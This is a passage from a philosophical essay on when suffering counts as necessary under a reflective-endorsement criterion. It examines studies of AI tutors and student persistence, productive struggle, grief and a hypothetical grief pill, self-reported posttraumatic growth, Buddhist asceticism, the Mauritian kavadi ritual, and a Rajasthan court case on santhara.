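| GPT Base | 42.1 (48% higher) | 26.7 (17% lower) |
| GPT Tutor | 64.5 (127% higher) | 31.7 (no reliable difference) |

GPT Base gave the right answer only about half the time, but its mistakes do not seem to have misled pupils much. Bastani and colleagues found little sign that pupils did worse on exam questions when the chatbot tended to get the matching practice problem wrong. Pupils' most common message to GPT Base was "What is the answer?", and the researchers concluded that pupils had mainly used it as a crutch.

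Neither AI group judged its own learning well. The GPT Base pupils did not think they had learned less or done worse in the exam. The GPT Tutor pupils thought they had done significantly better, but they had done about as well as pupils with a textbook. Withholding answers prevented the harm, but it didn't make the pupils learn more than they would have without AI.

Help may also make people quicker to give up. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) paid American adults to solve fraction problems, gave half of them access to GPT-5, and took it away without warning before the last three problems. The people who had been given access solved 57% of those problems and skipped 20%, while those who had worked alone throughout solved 74% and skipped 11%.

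That first experiment was flawed because it excluded anyone who solved fewer than three practice problems, which removed weak participants who worked alone but kept weak ones whom GPT-5 had helped. A second experiment used a separate pretest, and the gap shrank to 71% against 77%. The difference in skipping, 10% against 7%, was no longer statistically significant. A third experiment, on reading comprehension, again found more skipping after help, at 8% against 1%. Each session lasted about 15 minutes and the test came straight afterwards, so these experiments don't show how long the effect lasts.

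One explanation Liu and colleagues suggest is that quick answers change people's idea of how long a problem should take, which makes working alone feel harder. If so, a student's dislike of a hard problem partly reflects how much help she has recently had. A teacher who asks whether she approves of the struggle would get a different response after a month of quick answers than before it.

Evidence from ordinary schoolwork points the same way but is harder to interpret. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (Rismanchian et al., 2026) analysed 3.2 million interactions on an American mathematics platform. After ChatGPT's release, older students spent less time on problems they could easily paste into a chatbot, and on supervised tests their odds of answering such problems correctly fell by about 25% relative to graph-based ones. Hindustan Times' *Does AI stop children from learning?* describes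 a study of 27,000 Chinese pupils in which AI users scored 18% higher on homework than before but 20% below their classmates in exams. Those who used AI without rushing their homework scored only slightly lower in exams. The Chinese pupils chose whether to use AI, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

Refusing help is not always better. Walker, Fesler and colleagues at Stanford reviewed the research in November 2026 and found only 52 studies, out of 1,686 papers, that could credibly test cause and effect. Only 10 of those studies took place in American schools. Students generally learned more when they used AI for explanations or practice than when it did the work for them, but neither use helped consistently. Education Week's *Is AI Good or Bad for Learning?* (2026) quotes one of the reviewers, Susanna Loeb, who compares the question with asking whether paper is good or bad for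 learning.

Some of the favourable results are substantial. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026), 211 American undergraduates studied an unfamiliar technical topic, and those who used AI knew more about it immediately afterwards and a week later. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) reports a gain of 0.32 standard deviations, mostly on supervised pen-and-paper exams, though the plausible range is 0.06 to 0.59.

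The result that most challenges the belief that struggle helps students learn comes from a trial by Cao and colleagues, which Walker and colleagues include in their review. Some of the 199 college students got the correct answer and an explanation at once, while others first got encouragement and hints. The second group put in more mental effort and felt more independent, but scored lower on the final test. So students can also approve of a struggle that doesn't help them.

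A student who seems to misjudge her learning may be judging something the test didn't measure. In a trial in England with pupils aged 14 and 15, those who took notes on history passages understood and remembered more than those who only used a chatbot, yet pupils found the chatbot more helpful. Hofman, in *How note-taking and AI reading aids could work together to support learning*, notes that many pupils had asked the chatbot about things outside the passage, such as Mandela's life, which the test did not cover. If a pupil wanted to understand apartheid and the test measured her recall of one text, she may have been right that the chatbot helped.

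### A student who is refused the answer

Suppose a sixteen-year-old is stuck on a probability problem and asks her tutor for the answer. The tutor refuses and suggests only that she draw a tree of the possible outcomes. She makes two false starts, gets upset, and solves it after forty minutes. A month later she solves a similar problem in an exam and is glad that the tutor refused.

If the tutor had asked her at the start of term, she would have said that she wanted to be able to solve such problems herself and didn't mind some hard work. She would have been endorsing the goal and, loosely, evenings like this one, but she was not picturing one with a history essay also due. On the Tuesday, she rejects the struggle. She is tired and cross, so this may not count as reflection, but it would be too convenient to dismiss everyone's objections because they are suffering when they make them. She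 knows how miserable she is and whether she is getting anywhere, and in a month she will have forgotten much of that. After the exam she approves of the struggle, and if that answer counts, her suffering was necessary.

Her later approval is less informative than it looks, because she knows that she struggled and then did well, but not how she would have done if the tutor had explained the solution and given her three more problems. In Cao's trial, the students who got answers straight away did better. Like Verstappen, she may also approve mainly because things turned out well.

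The tutor has to decide when the student's later approval is only a prediction. The philosopher Gerald Dworkin described parents' restrictions on children as a kind of wager that the child will later see the sense in them. There is a similar wager in Anthropic's rule that its Claude models should encourage only reliance that a user would endorse on reflection.

To have good grounds for the wager, the tutor must know that struggling will teach this student more than an easier method would. This is the same test of a less painful route that applies to the athlete. Trials can give only an average effect, and only for similar tasks. The tutor must also know that the problem is within her reach, and can judge this better from her false starts than from any published study. Finally, the tutor must know that she will care about being able to do probability. If she drops mathematics in June and never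 thinks about it again, she may see no point in the evening's struggle, even if she learned a great deal from it.

Her approval must also come from what she gained, not just from the treatment. A school could teach its pupils to be grateful for every hardship, and they would later approve of having copied out the same line five hundred times. Their gratitude would be sincere, but it wouldn't be evidence that the copying was worthwhile, because they would feel it even if the copying had achieved nothing.

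Even a teacher who knows all this will sometimes be wrong. A teacher might refuse to give thirty students the answer and correctly predict that twenty-four will later be glad. Under the criterion, the struggle was necessary for those twenty-four and unnecessary for the other six, but the teacher can't tell at the time which six. Whether to refuse all thirty depends on what the six stand to lose. One irritating evening seems acceptable, but the refusal is harder to defend if some of them conclude that they are stupid and give up the subject. The criterion has no rule for weighing one student's later approval against another's regret.

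### Counting only informed approval

One repair is to count only the approval students give once they know that they can misjudge how much they are learning. Deslauriers and colleagues tried telling students this in another physics course, where the instructor gave a 20-minute talk near the start on why active lessons can feel less effective than they are. At the end of the semester, over 65% of students said their opinion of active learning had improved, and 75% said the talk had helped them feel more favourable towards it.

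There was no comparison group, so the talk may have helped less than the students thought. They also had a whole semester of active lessons, and the researchers think students can discover the benefits without being told. Still, students can correct their misjudgment without the frustration going away. A student can feel that she is learning nothing, remember that this feeling is unreliable, and decide to carry on, which is close to what reflective endorsement is supposed to be.

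Getting students to act on what they know is harder. INSEAD Knowledge's *How On‑Demand AI Assistance Undermines Learning* describes a chess trial in which over 200 students trained for 12 weeks with an AI tutor that gave automatic tips at important moments. Half of them could also press a button to request more help. They improved by 30%, while the others improved by 64%. Their requests rose from about five per game in the first week to eleven in the last. Requesting help hurt learning on positions that were difficult but manageable for that player, and made little difference on trivial or hopelessly hard ones.

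The students with the button knew that they were overusing it. According to Knowledge at Wharton's *When Does AI Assistance Undermine Learning?*, one told the researchers that the button would not help in games against humans, and another said, "I want to think for myself, not use the button." The researchers interviewed them afterwards, so some of this insight may be hindsight. But if the students felt this way while playing, they were much like Frankfurt's unwilling addict.

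For these students, informed approval gives the right verdict. They endorsed the struggle but clicked the button anyway, so treating each click as a considered choice would have misread them. They needed help sticking to their own judgment. A tutor could ask at the start of the course whether a student wants the button disabled during games, and let her change her mind between games but not in the middle of one. This would restrict her during a game, but she would have chosen the restriction herself.

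Less drastic help can work too. *Optimizing self-organized study orders* reports that students made better use of interleaved practice when researchers both corrected their false beliefs about it and prompted them to think about how they were studying.

Such approval can only be so well informed, because the teacher often doesn't know the facts either. To talk honestly about productive struggle, the teacher would have to mention that hints did worse than immediate answers in Cao's trial, and that average results may not apply to the student listening. If she then says a method isn't working for her, the teacher ought to check her work before telling her that her feelings are misleading.

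### Students who understand and still decline

Some students would decline even if they knew all this, because they dislike mixed practice. In *Students' Perceptions of Effective Math Learning Strategies*, 30% of students thought mixed practice was more effective than practising one topic at a time, but only 18% preferred it. Students who found mixed practice harder were somewhat more likely to think it ineffective and much more likely to dislike it.

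An adult art history student in a compulsory statistics course may accept that mixed practice would teach her more, but still want to pass with as little trouble as possible and spend her weekends drawing. She isn't confused and, unlike the chess players, she doesn't wish she wanted something else. Under the criterion, imposing the extra difficulty on her would be unnecessary suffering, which seems right even if she would thank the teacher in ten years. Her teacher owes her an accurate account of what she is giving up and, where possible, an easier way to do the work.

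A student who can't do the statistics has no claim to a pass. A university that fails her is refusing to certify something false, which is different from making her struggle for her own good. Similarly, a nursing school can insist that a reluctant student practise calculating doses because her future patients could die from her mistakes. That reason holds whether or not she ever endorses the practice.

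A twelve-year-old's refusal to learn fractions is a harder case. It counts for less than a gymnast's refusal because a lesson on fractions is unlikely to injure her, and stopping may close off every subject that depends on fractions before she knows whether she wants any of them. Protecting her future choices is a decent reason to make her continue, even if she never comes to approve. But it justifies only as much difficulty as learning fractions requires, so if she understands the explanation and asks to see a worked example first, the teacher should probably show her one.

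## Grief and reported growth after loss

The art history student knows what the extra difficulty would do for her and can decide that she doesn't want it. A woman whose mother has just died did not choose to grieve and isn't grieving to achieve anything, but she may still not want anyone to take the grief away.

A mourner who endorses her grief, like Kauppinen's bereaved mother, would not endorse the death, so she has to judge the grief separately. If she judged the two together, the criterion would class nearly all grief as unnecessary.

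### A pill that ends grief

In *Head Case*, a *New Yorker* essay on psychiatry, Menand (2010) imagines a pill that relieves the sleeplessness, weeping and loss of appetite of bereavement without weakening the mourner's love for the dead or her memory of them. He assumes that grief fades by itself after six months, so the pill only lets her feel today as she would feel in six months anyway. He guesses that most people would refuse it (quoted in Big Think).

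If mourners are right to refuse the pill, the pain of grief may be constitutively necessary, like the penitent's remorse. Someone who knew that her mother was dead, remembered her fondly and felt no sorrow would not be grieving at all. One could accept this claim about what grief is and still think that people would be better off without grief, so a mourner who refuses the pill must also think that grieving is worth the pain.

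Greenberg (2010), a philosopher answering a reader's question about Menand's pill, would take it without hesitation. If grief is just a painful feeling, he argues, it is like a headache, for which people take aspirin. If grief consists of thoughts about the person who died, the pill would not affect those thoughts and would "simply eliminate unnecessary suffering". He compares grief with the anger we want from a friend when somebody has wronged us. We want the friend to think that we were treated unjustly, and angry feeling without that thought would be no use to us. But this shows only that the feeling is not enough by itself, since we would also be disappointed by a friend who calmly agreed that it was unjust and felt nothing.

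Another philosopher, Jennifer Church, replied that grief keeps alive the mourner's longing as well as her fond thoughts, and that without the feeling she would lose a bond between her thoughts and her actions. Church added that painful feelings can be valuable even if they are not essential to grief, for instance by making people spend longer on important thoughts. In that case the pain would be only a means, and the mourner could take the pill if spending an hour each evening with photograph albums worked as well.

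It matters exactly what the pill removes. In *Good Grief?*, published by Practical Ethics, the philosopher Roger Crisp discusses the drug Helen slips into the wine in the *Odyssey*, which would keep a man from crying that day even if he saw his brother murdered. This sounds monstrous, but Crisp suggests Helen may want to remove only the unpleasant feeling. Telemachus, whose father Odysseus is missing, could then still admire him, think his death would be terrible and go on searching for him. It is much less obvious that such a son has stopped loving his father.

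A mourner can refuse the pill for reasons that have nothing to do with constitutive necessity. She may doubt that it is safe, or disapprove of taking drugs for unhappiness, an attitude the psychiatrist Gerald Klerman called "pharmacological Calvinism". She may worry about what her sister will think. She may hope that grief will teach her something, in which case she should accept a pill that taught her the same thing without the pain. To find out why she refuses, someone would have to ask her to suppose that the pill is harmless, that nobody will ever know she took it, and that she will lose nothing else she cares about. If she still refuses because she thinks it would be wrong not to hurt, she values the pain as part of her response to the death.

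Even that refusal would show only what she values. It wouldn't show that love requires pain, or that her brother loved their mother less if he took the pill. She may also value only some of her grief and welcome something to help her sleep, and she might well answer differently after many bad nights.

There is little evidence on how many people would refuse the pill. Greenberg found that most of the people he asked were disinclined to take it, but they were his friends and family. In 2011, Eryn Newman, Elizabeth Loftus and colleagues found that attitudes to drugs that dampen traumatic memories depended on the context and on the country people lived in. Those drugs would weaken the memory itself, which Menand's pill leaves intact, so people could reasonably accept one and refuse the other.

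Menand's detail about the six months makes refusing the pill harder to justify. If the daughter won't be betraying her mother by sleeping well in September, it is unclear why sleeping well in March would be a betrayal. She could answer that taking the pill is like the marathon runner getting a lift to the finish line. But this works only if grieving is worth doing, and many people seem to grieve rather little.

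### What quick recovery reveals

In *Love and Death*, Moller (2007) describes research suggesting that most people who lose a spouse recover surprisingly fast. In one study, nearly half the participants did not show even mild depression. In another, bereaved people had more symptoms than a comparison group at two months but not afterwards. About one in ten become markedly happier after the death. Some people never recover, and Moller admits that later research could revise the general picture. The mourners were mostly reporting on themselves, but he thinks they were more likely to exaggerate their grief than to hide it, because others expect them to grieve and like them better when they do.

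He argues only that we have two reasons to regret our resilience, which its benefits may well outweigh. He does not recommend longer grief or conclude that people who recover quickly never cared about the person who died. They would often have risked their lives for that person, and people also recover quickly from losing a job or the use of their legs.

One of Moller's reasons is that resilience suggests we are less important to each other than we assume. A baseball player who thinks he is vital to his team is wrong if the team does just as well after he leaves. Similarly, if a widow is soon as happy as before, her husband was less important to her than he probably assumed. Moller's other reason is that resilience is a kind of blindness. He thinks we perceive the value of things partly through our emotions, so a widow who no longer feels her loss cannot fully take in how great it is, even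 though she knows all the facts.

For readers who see nothing to regret in resilience, Moller imagines the Super-resilient, who adore their spouses but shrug and turn on the television when a spouse suddenly dies. Most of us find this disturbing, which suggests that there is something to regret about milder resilience too. The Sub-resilient, at the other extreme, have grief as raw after fifty years as after half an hour. Nobody would want to be like them, but Moller thinks their view of what they have lost is harder to dismiss.

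Crisp's reply to one of his readers raises a difficulty for the argument about blindness. He asked what aspect of reality he would miss if he could no longer grieve. The only one he could think of was that grieving was appropriate, and he doubted that there is any such property. Moller would probably distinguish knowing that someone has died from having absorbed it. That difference seems real, but it is less clear that a person must go on hurting to have absorbed a death. Someone can absorb it fully in the first month and remember afterwards what she understood.

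If Moller is right, the date of the endorsement matters a lot. Two years after the funeral, the daughter may say that she needn't have been so miserable, but by then she can no longer fully perceive the loss. In the first week she perceives it much better, but she is a poor judge of how long she will suffer, since people badly overestimate this. So neither answer is fully informed. The criterion also leaves out the husband in Moller's argument about importance, who hoped that his wife would be devastated. He may have reason to be disappointed, but it's hard to see why his hopes should make her suffering necessary.

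Smuts (2015), in *Love and Death: The Problem of Resilience*, thinks we are dismayed most by the prospect that we will stop caring about the person we loved, not by blindness. If so, the daughter's later answer would have even less authority. She would be like a retired runner who has lost all interest in running, and whose verdict on her old races partly reflects that she now wants other things.

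### Whether grief has a purpose

Cholbi (2018), in *Regret, Resilience, and the Nature of Grief*, agrees with Moller that resilience can be regrettable but thinks Moller treats grief too much like a single perception. Grief usually includes anger, anxiety and other feelings besides sadness, and unfolds over time. It is also an activity in which people keep turning their attention to the death because they don't yet understand what it means to them, as Augustine did when he kept looking for a dead friend in places they had known. Cholbi thinks the goal of this activity is to put the relationship with the dead person on new terms. He thinks its special benefit is self-knowledge, and that people who grieve badly can fail themselves by missing it.

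This supports the comparison with the marathon, because a daughter who took the pill in March would not have done the work that normally gets people to where they are by September. But it also weakens the case for the pain, because Cholbi regards suffering as an essential part of grief but only one part, and judges it by what it contributes to self-knowledge. If a mourner could attend just as closely to her mother's death while hurting half as much, half of her pain would contribute nothing. Cholbi's account also favours the daughter's later answer, since she can't say what she has learned from grieving until she has learned it. Even then, she can be wrong about what she learned. A son who is proud that he was back at work on the Monday may never notice what he avoided thinking about.

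In *Do Reasons Expire?*, Marušić (2018) asks how it could be all right to stop grieving when the reason for grief remains. His mother died suddenly at 55, and he expected to grieve for as long as she mattered to him. To his surprise, he was living much as before within a few weeks, and this seemed all right, even though his reason for grieving, that she had died, was still true.

Marušić argues that the obvious answer, that he had to get on with his life, gives the wrong kind of reason. It shows that it was good for him to stop grieving, just as it might be good for someone to believe that her lost dog is alive, but not that there was any less to grieve about. He also considers Martha Nussbaum's account of grieving for her mother. Nussbaum gradually stopped expecting to see her mother at Thanksgiving, and her mother became someone who *had been* central to her life. Marušić accepts that this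 explains part of the change, but he asks why it isn't a further loss that his own mother is no longer central to his life, for instance when she missed the birth of her grandchildren.

Marušić rejects the view that reasons for grief never expire and that everyone who recovers is ignoring them. He thinks it doesn't fit human beings, who can go wrong by getting stuck in grief as well as by feeling too little. In a later short essay, *The loss remains, so why does intense grief usually fade?*, he says that it is reasonable for grief to fade although there is no reason for it to fade. A mourner thinks about the person who died, but she can also think about herself as an observer would and see that grief has a role in human life and ends when it has fulfilled that role. He calls this "double vision" because she can't keep both perspectives in focus at once.

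This is a problem for the endorsement criterion, which requires asking the mourner whether her suffering is acceptable to her. On Marušić's account, that question changes the subject from her mother to herself. If she answers "yes, because my mother is dead", she may mean only that grief is the right response, not that the experience is worth it for her. She could think her grief was fitting and still wish she had the pill. Anyone applying the criterion therefore has to ask her both whether grief is called for and whether she accepts what it is doing to her. Only the second is the endorsement the criterion requires. Marušić's account doesn't favour either date for asking her, because the new mourner who can't imagine stopping and the recovered one who is at peace can both be responding reasonably.

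Ratcliffe, Richardson and Millar (2023), in *On the Appropriateness of Grief to its Object*, argue that such puzzles come from a mistake about what people grieve over. They think mourners grieve mainly over lost possibilities in life, which they understand and deal with over a long period. A widower might discover in June that there will be no summer holiday, and in December that he doesn't know whom to cook for. If that is right, his grief can fade because he has worked through most of what he lost, and he is then in a good position to judge the whole process. But Marušić could object that he grieved for his mother because *she* had died, not mainly because his own life had become emptier.

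### When clinicians would treat the grief

Grief that doesn't fade can qualify as a mental disorder. Marušić quotes an earlier edition of the American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual, which listed a form of persistent grief as a condition for further study. The 2022 revision, DSM-5-TR, made prolonged grief disorder a full diagnosis. An adult qualifies only if the death happened at least twelve months ago and, nearly every day for the past month, she has longed intensely for the dead person or been preoccupied with thoughts of them. She must also have at least three of eight other symptoms:

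- feeling that part of herself has died
- disbelief about the death
- avoiding reminders that the person is dead
- intense emotional pain
- difficulty returning to friends, interests or plans
- emotional numbness
- feeling that life is meaningless
- intense loneliness

The symptoms must cause significant distress or impairment, and the grief must clearly last longer and be more severe than is normal in the person's society, culture or religion. The World Health Organization's classification, ICD-11, sets the minimum duration at six months instead of twelve. Lundorff and colleagues pooled 14 studies in 2017 and estimated that about one in ten adults bereaved by non-violent deaths had the disorder, though those studies used older definitions.

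Suppose a widower has gone to his wife's grave every day for three years, no longer sees his friends and tells his doctor that he doesn't want to feel better. A diagnosis of prolonged grief disorder can't show that he is wrong, because it depends partly on what other people expect. Moller's imagined Sub-resilient would not have the disorder, because fifty years of agony would be normal among them. Marušić thinks there is something wrong with being stuck in grief, and most people would agree. But the widower could reply that he loved his wife more than most people love anyone.

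His doctor can check his reasons for approving of his grief. If he believes that treatment would make him forget his wife, he is mistaken, since therapists who treat the disorder try to help people live with a loss, not forget the person. If he believes that he owes her his misery, medical facts can't settle whether he is right. It is harder to tell whether his approval is a symptom of the disorder, because a man who finds life meaningless will see little point in recovering. But if the doctor dismisses his approval for that reason, nobody with the diagnosis could endorse their grief, and the criterion would have no role. It is fairer to check whether he still approves on his better days, or after trying treatment for a couple of months with the option of stopping. If he does, the criterion classes his suffering as necessary, though the doctor can still ask again next year.

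### "The loss made me a better person"

Many people who would never have chosen a loss say afterwards that it made them stronger or kinder. They are claiming both that they have changed and that the loss caused the change. Psychologists call such improvement posttraumatic growth and usually measure it with the Posttraumatic Growth Inventory, a list of 21 statements such as "I have more compassion for others". People rate how far each is true of them as a result of their crisis. They can report that they did not change, but not that they got worse.

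To check these reports, researchers need to know what people were like before the crisis. Boals, Bedford and Callahan (2019), in *Perceptions of Change after a Trauma and Perceived Posttraumatic Growth*, questioned 282 American students at the start of a semester and 221 of them again at the end. In between, 64 had been through a potentially traumatic event. Both times, the students rated how true the inventory's statements were of them at that moment, and the difference between the two ratings measured how much they had changed. At the end, they also recalled how they had been at the start and filled in the standard inventory.

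The table gives the results for the 64. A correlation of 1 would mean that two scores rise and fall together perfectly, and a correlation of 0 would mean that they are unrelated.

| Score | How the researchers got it | Correlation with measured change | Correlation with increase in distress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured change | Rating at the end minus rating at the start | – | −0.27 |
| Recalled change | Rating at the end minus recalled rating for the start | 0.67 | −0.35 |
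| Growth inventory | Direct question about change caused by the event | −0.22 (not significant) | 0.43 |

Students who reported more growth on the standard inventory had not improved more than those who reported less. They had become more distressed and tended more towards avoidance, such as refusing to believe that something had happened. On average, the 64 students' self-ratings fell slightly over the semester.

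Recalled change matched measured change much better, but the correlation of 0.67 overstates its accuracy. Both scores use the same ratings from the end of the semester, so they would be correlated even if students remembered the start badly. A more informative figure is the correlation between what all the students recalled about the start and what they had said then. It was 0.59, so their memories accounted for about 35% of the variation in their original answers. People seem to have a rough idea of how they have changed, but their answers don't reflect it when someone asks how much a terrible event improved them.

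The sample was small, and only four students named a violent or accidental death as their worst event. At most a few months had passed since the events, and growth may take years. But other studies support the main result. An earlier study by Patricia Frazier and colleagues, with a similar design and about twice as many traumatised students, found a correlation of only 0.22 between the inventory and measured change. Boals and colleagues list five more studies that found no relation and one that did.

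Park and Sinnott (2018), in *Testing the Validity of Self-Reported Posttraumatic Growth in Young Adult Cancer Survivors*, followed 83 survivors for a year. Changes in their growth scores did not track changes in optimism or social support, and only weakly tracked changes in faith. Survivors who reported more growth at first had somewhat less positive emotion a year later than at the start. This is weaker evidence against growth than it may look, because nobody had tested the survivors before they had cancer, and they were on average nearly four years past diagnosis, so any growth may already have happened. Park and Sinnott also treat the stability of the reports over the year as evidence against them, but a woman who became braver during chemotherapy could truthfully give the same report every year afterward.

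In *Character Growth Following Collective Life Events*, Gander and Wagner (2021) surveyed 366 German-speaking adults who had taken a test of 24 character strengths before the COVID-19 pandemic. In the summer of 2020, participants thought they had improved in 21 of the 24 strengths. When 150 of them retook the test, their scores had risen only for prudence and humility, and with 24 comparisons the small rise in humility could easily be chance. Participants perceived the most improvement in gratitude, where the measured change was zero. Across the strengths, the typical correlation between perceived and measured change was 0.07.

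These people also thought that a partner, relative or friend had improved in much the same ways. They may have believed that a pandemic makes everyone more grateful and applied that belief to themselves and the people around them, so the similarity doesn't necessarily confirm that they had changed. Most of them had lived through restrictions rather than a bereavement, so the study is better evidence of how people judge their own character than of how a death affects it.

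These tests compare one set of answers with another rather than measuring character directly. A man who has become more grateful may also have raised his standards, and so give himself the same mark as before. Growth might also take a form that the questionnaires miss. On Janaway's reading of Nietzsche, growing through suffering partly consists in coming to terms with it, and a widow could do this without scoring higher for optimism. So the studies show that people's reports of growth after loss are poor evidence that it has happened, but they don't rule out that loss improves some people. Gander and Wagner cite a review of the wider research that similarly found several theories of how adversity might improve personality but little evidence that it does.

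Even real growth would not make the suffering necessary as a means if people could grow without it. Mangelsdorf and Eid (2015), in *What makes a thriver?*, asked 683 people in the United States and India about the best and worst events of their lives, and found that people who reported growth after the worst events tended to report it after the best ones too. Perhaps good events can improve people as much as bad ones. But Mangelsdorf and Eid surveyed each person only once, so they may just have found people who like to describe their lives as a story of progress.

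### When the growth did not happen

Suppose the daughter says five years later that her grief was worth it because it made her more patient with other people, but her husband and children have noticed no difference. Her approval then rests on a false belief, like the athlete's approval of a useless drill, so it doesn't make her grief necessary.

Her grief may still have been necessary, because she may have other grounds for approving of it. Someone could find out by asking whether she would still accept it if it had left her as patient as before. If she says yes, because her mother had died and she didn't want to feel nothing, her endorsement never depended on growth. If she says no, her endorsement did depend on growth, and she no longer endorses her grief unless she finds another reason to.

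There is seldom any point in telling her this, because nobody can now spare her the grief and her belief may be helping her. Boals and colleagues point out that someone in great distress might convince herself that she has grown and feel somewhat better as a result. Researchers would then find high growth scores among distressed people even though the belief was helping them. Park and Sinnott advise therapists to listen to such accounts without encouraging or discouraging them. That seems right for a therapist, but a friend or chatbot that suggests to her that she has grown has helped produce her approval and can't then treat it as independent evidence.

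The mistake does more harm when someone relies on it to decide about other people. A doctor who has heard fifty patients say that grief made them stronger might hesitate to offer the next grieving patient something to help him sleep. Their reports are sincere, but the studies give the doctor little reason to believe that grief strengthened them, and none of them was speaking for this patient. The doctor should ask him whether he wants help sleeping.

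## Ascetic practice and painful initiation

Unlike people who are grieving, ascetics choose their pain. Some fast or pierce their skin because they think it will help them achieve something, and others because they think they owe it to a god. Someone who believes he owes a god pain may be endorsing the pain itself, and sparing him the pain would stop him from doing what he set out to do.

### Gautama gives up fasting

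Siddhartha Gautama, who became the Buddha, is the best-known ascetic to change his mind about painful practice. In *The Longer Discourse to Saccaka*, an early Buddhist text, he describes leaving home and mastering what two meditation teachers can offer, which doesn't satisfy him. He then tries to reach awakening, a complete release from suffering, through harsh exertion. He holds his breath until his head feels as if someone were slicing it open, and he eats so little that he becomes dangerously weak. Eventually he decides that nobody has ever borne more pain for this purpose and that it has gained him nothing. He remembers sitting peacefully under a tree as a boy and wonders whether that kind of pleasure could be the way to awakening. He is too weak to reach it easily, so he eats some rice and porridge. Five monks who have been attending him leave in disgust because they think he is now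 living in luxury.

Gautama still approved of his fasting the day before he ended it. He had thought about it at length, and nobody was forcing him. On a simple reading of the criterion, his hunger was necessary that day, but the same feeling of hunger would have been unnecessary the next. The difference makes some sense because he no longer had his reason for bearing the hunger, so a friend who pressed food on him would by then have been helping him rather than meddling.

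The stricter reading, which requires informed approval, makes Gautama's fasting unnecessary even on the first day. He fasted to reach awakening, and by his own later account it was useless, so his approval rested on a false belief, like the gymnasts' acceptance of daily weigh-ins. But the gymnasts' coaches could have asked a sports scientist, whereas Gautama's companions believed in austerity as much as he did. If he was fasting to find out whether it worked, he could endorse it as a gamble, as an athlete can endorse an unproven training method, and his suffering was necessary until he had his answer. He may even have needed a lot of it, because his case against austerity depends on his having gone as far as anyone could, and his companions could have dismissed a week's fast as not trying hard enough.

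In *Ascetic Actions*, set after his awakening, Gautama is delighted to be free of his austerities, which he calls "that useless practice". Māra, the tempter in Buddhist stories, objects that he has strayed from the path that makes people pure. Gautama is certain the austerities were useless, but that doesn't quite settle whether he would rather have skipped them or was glad to have ruled them out.

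Some of this may never have happened. Polak, in *Did the Buddha practice asceticism prior to his awakening?*, questions whether there are good grounds for calling the Buddha an ascetic at all. The order of events is also puzzling, because Gautama realises before he starts his austerities that pain makes no difference to awakening, just as wet wood won't catch fire however hard someone rubs it. Ancient Buddhist Texts' *Prince Bodhi* points out that a man who had realised this would be unlikely to begin six years of extreme asceticism, and that a Sanskrit version puts the comparison afterwards. The order matters because a man who already knew that pain was irrelevant to awakening could not have endorsed it as a means.

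The Buddha accepted some painful effort. In *At Devadaha* he compares a monk to a fletcher, who heats an arrow shaft only until it is straight. A monk who notices that comfort makes him worse and hardship makes him better should accept the hardship until he has achieved his aim. His pain is instrumentally necessary, and he can check this by watching how he changes.

In the same text the Buddha argues with Jains, who practise austerity to wear away the effects of past wrongdoing. They tell him that they approve of their teacher's doctrine. He replies that approval can turn out to be right or wrong, and so can agreement reached by pondering a view, which is uncomfortably close to reflective endorsement. This is a Buddhist account of an argument with rivals, and the Jains give up rather easily. But the Buddha is right about anyone who accepts pain as a means, because thinking carefully about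 a method doesn't show that it works.

### The kavadi in Mauritius

Xygalatas, Khan and colleagues (2019), in *Effects of extreme ritual practices on psychophysiological well-being*, studied the kavadi, an annual Tamil Hindu ritual for the god Murugan. Men pierce their bodies with needles, hooks or rods and spend several hours carrying heavy portable altars to a hilltop temple. Many do it to keep a vow they made in exchange for a favour. A man who promised Murugan an ordeal if his son recovered might well refuse an anaesthetic, because the pain is part of what he promised and is therefore constitutively necessary for him.

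The researchers enrolled 39 men in the town of Quatre Bornes in Mauritius, leaving out women because they take part only in milder ways. Nineteen of the men were going to perform the ritual, and the other 20 belonged to the same temple but were not. Two of the 19 dropped out early. For three separate weeks, one before the festival, one during it and one after it, the men wore an armband that recorded how well they slept and how much their skin sweated, which is a sign of stress. The researchers also checked their heart rate daily. In the first and last weeks, the men answered questions about depression, anxiety, quality of life and general health. The researchers measured pain by counting piercings instead of asking the men how much it hurt. Most had only one or two, but a few had a hundred or more.

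Three weeks after the festival, the researchers found no lasting physical harm. Depression and anxiety, which were low to begin with, had not changed. The men who had performed the ritual rated their health about half a point higher than before on a five-point scale, a gain of 0.61 points relative to the other men (p = 0.04). They also gained 0.29 points in quality of life relative to the others (p = 0.05), but about half of that difference came from a decline among the men who hadn't taken part. Participants with many piercings reported better health afterwards than those with few.

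These results are fragile. The researchers compared the two groups on seven outcomes, and neither difference would remain statistically significant after correcting for that many tests. Only four men had a large number of piercings. With so few participants, the study could also have missed an uncommon harm such as a serious infection.

The men also chose whether to take part, which makes it hard to say what caused the improvement. Someone who makes a vow when he is feeling ill may feel better two months later anyway. A man who expects a ritual to heal him may also rate his health more generously. Xygalatas and colleagues adjusted for age, body mass and physical activity, but not for differences they hadn't measured. Random assignment would have dealt with most of this, but devotees probably wouldn't let chance decide whether they keep a promise to their god.

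Even a perfect trial would not show whether the men endorsed their pain, because a man could feel no healthier and still be glad that he kept his word.

Poorer men were more likely to choose many piercings (p = 0.05). Xygalatas and colleagues offer status as one explanation, since the community regards regular participants as more devout and trustworthy. A poor man can sincerely approve of a hundred piercings as a way to earn that respect and still notice that his richer neighbours seem to earn it with less pain.

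It is also hard to say what an *informed* devotee would believe. The man who suffers in return for his son's recovery thinks that Murugan brought it about. Nobody can check this the way a sports scientist can check whether a drill works. If the belief had to be true, an atheist official would class all the suffering at the festival as unnecessary, a priest would disagree, and the devotee's own judgment would no longer matter. It seems better to require only that he knows what evidence can settle, such as the risk of infection and whether a doctor could treat his son. The drawback is that some people will count as endorsing their suffering for a god who doesn't exist.

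### The court case over santhara

Indian courts have considered whether a believer's own judgment is enough when a practice ends in death. Santhara, also called sallekhana, is a Jain vow to fast until death. In 2006 Nikhil Soni, a lawyer in Jaipur, asked the Rajasthan High Court to have the authorities treat it as suicide.

In the Rajasthan High Court's *Nikhil Soni V/s Union of India* (2015), Soni alleged that people use santhara to gain social standing, and that the family and community force anyone who has taken the vow to complete it, sometimes by physical restraint. Jain organisations replied that santhara is a voluntary vow for people who face old age, incurable illness or some unavoidable calamity. They said that a person should first discuss it frankly with a religious teacher, and has plenty of time to reconsider. The state government sided with them and said that Soni had produced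 no evidence of force.

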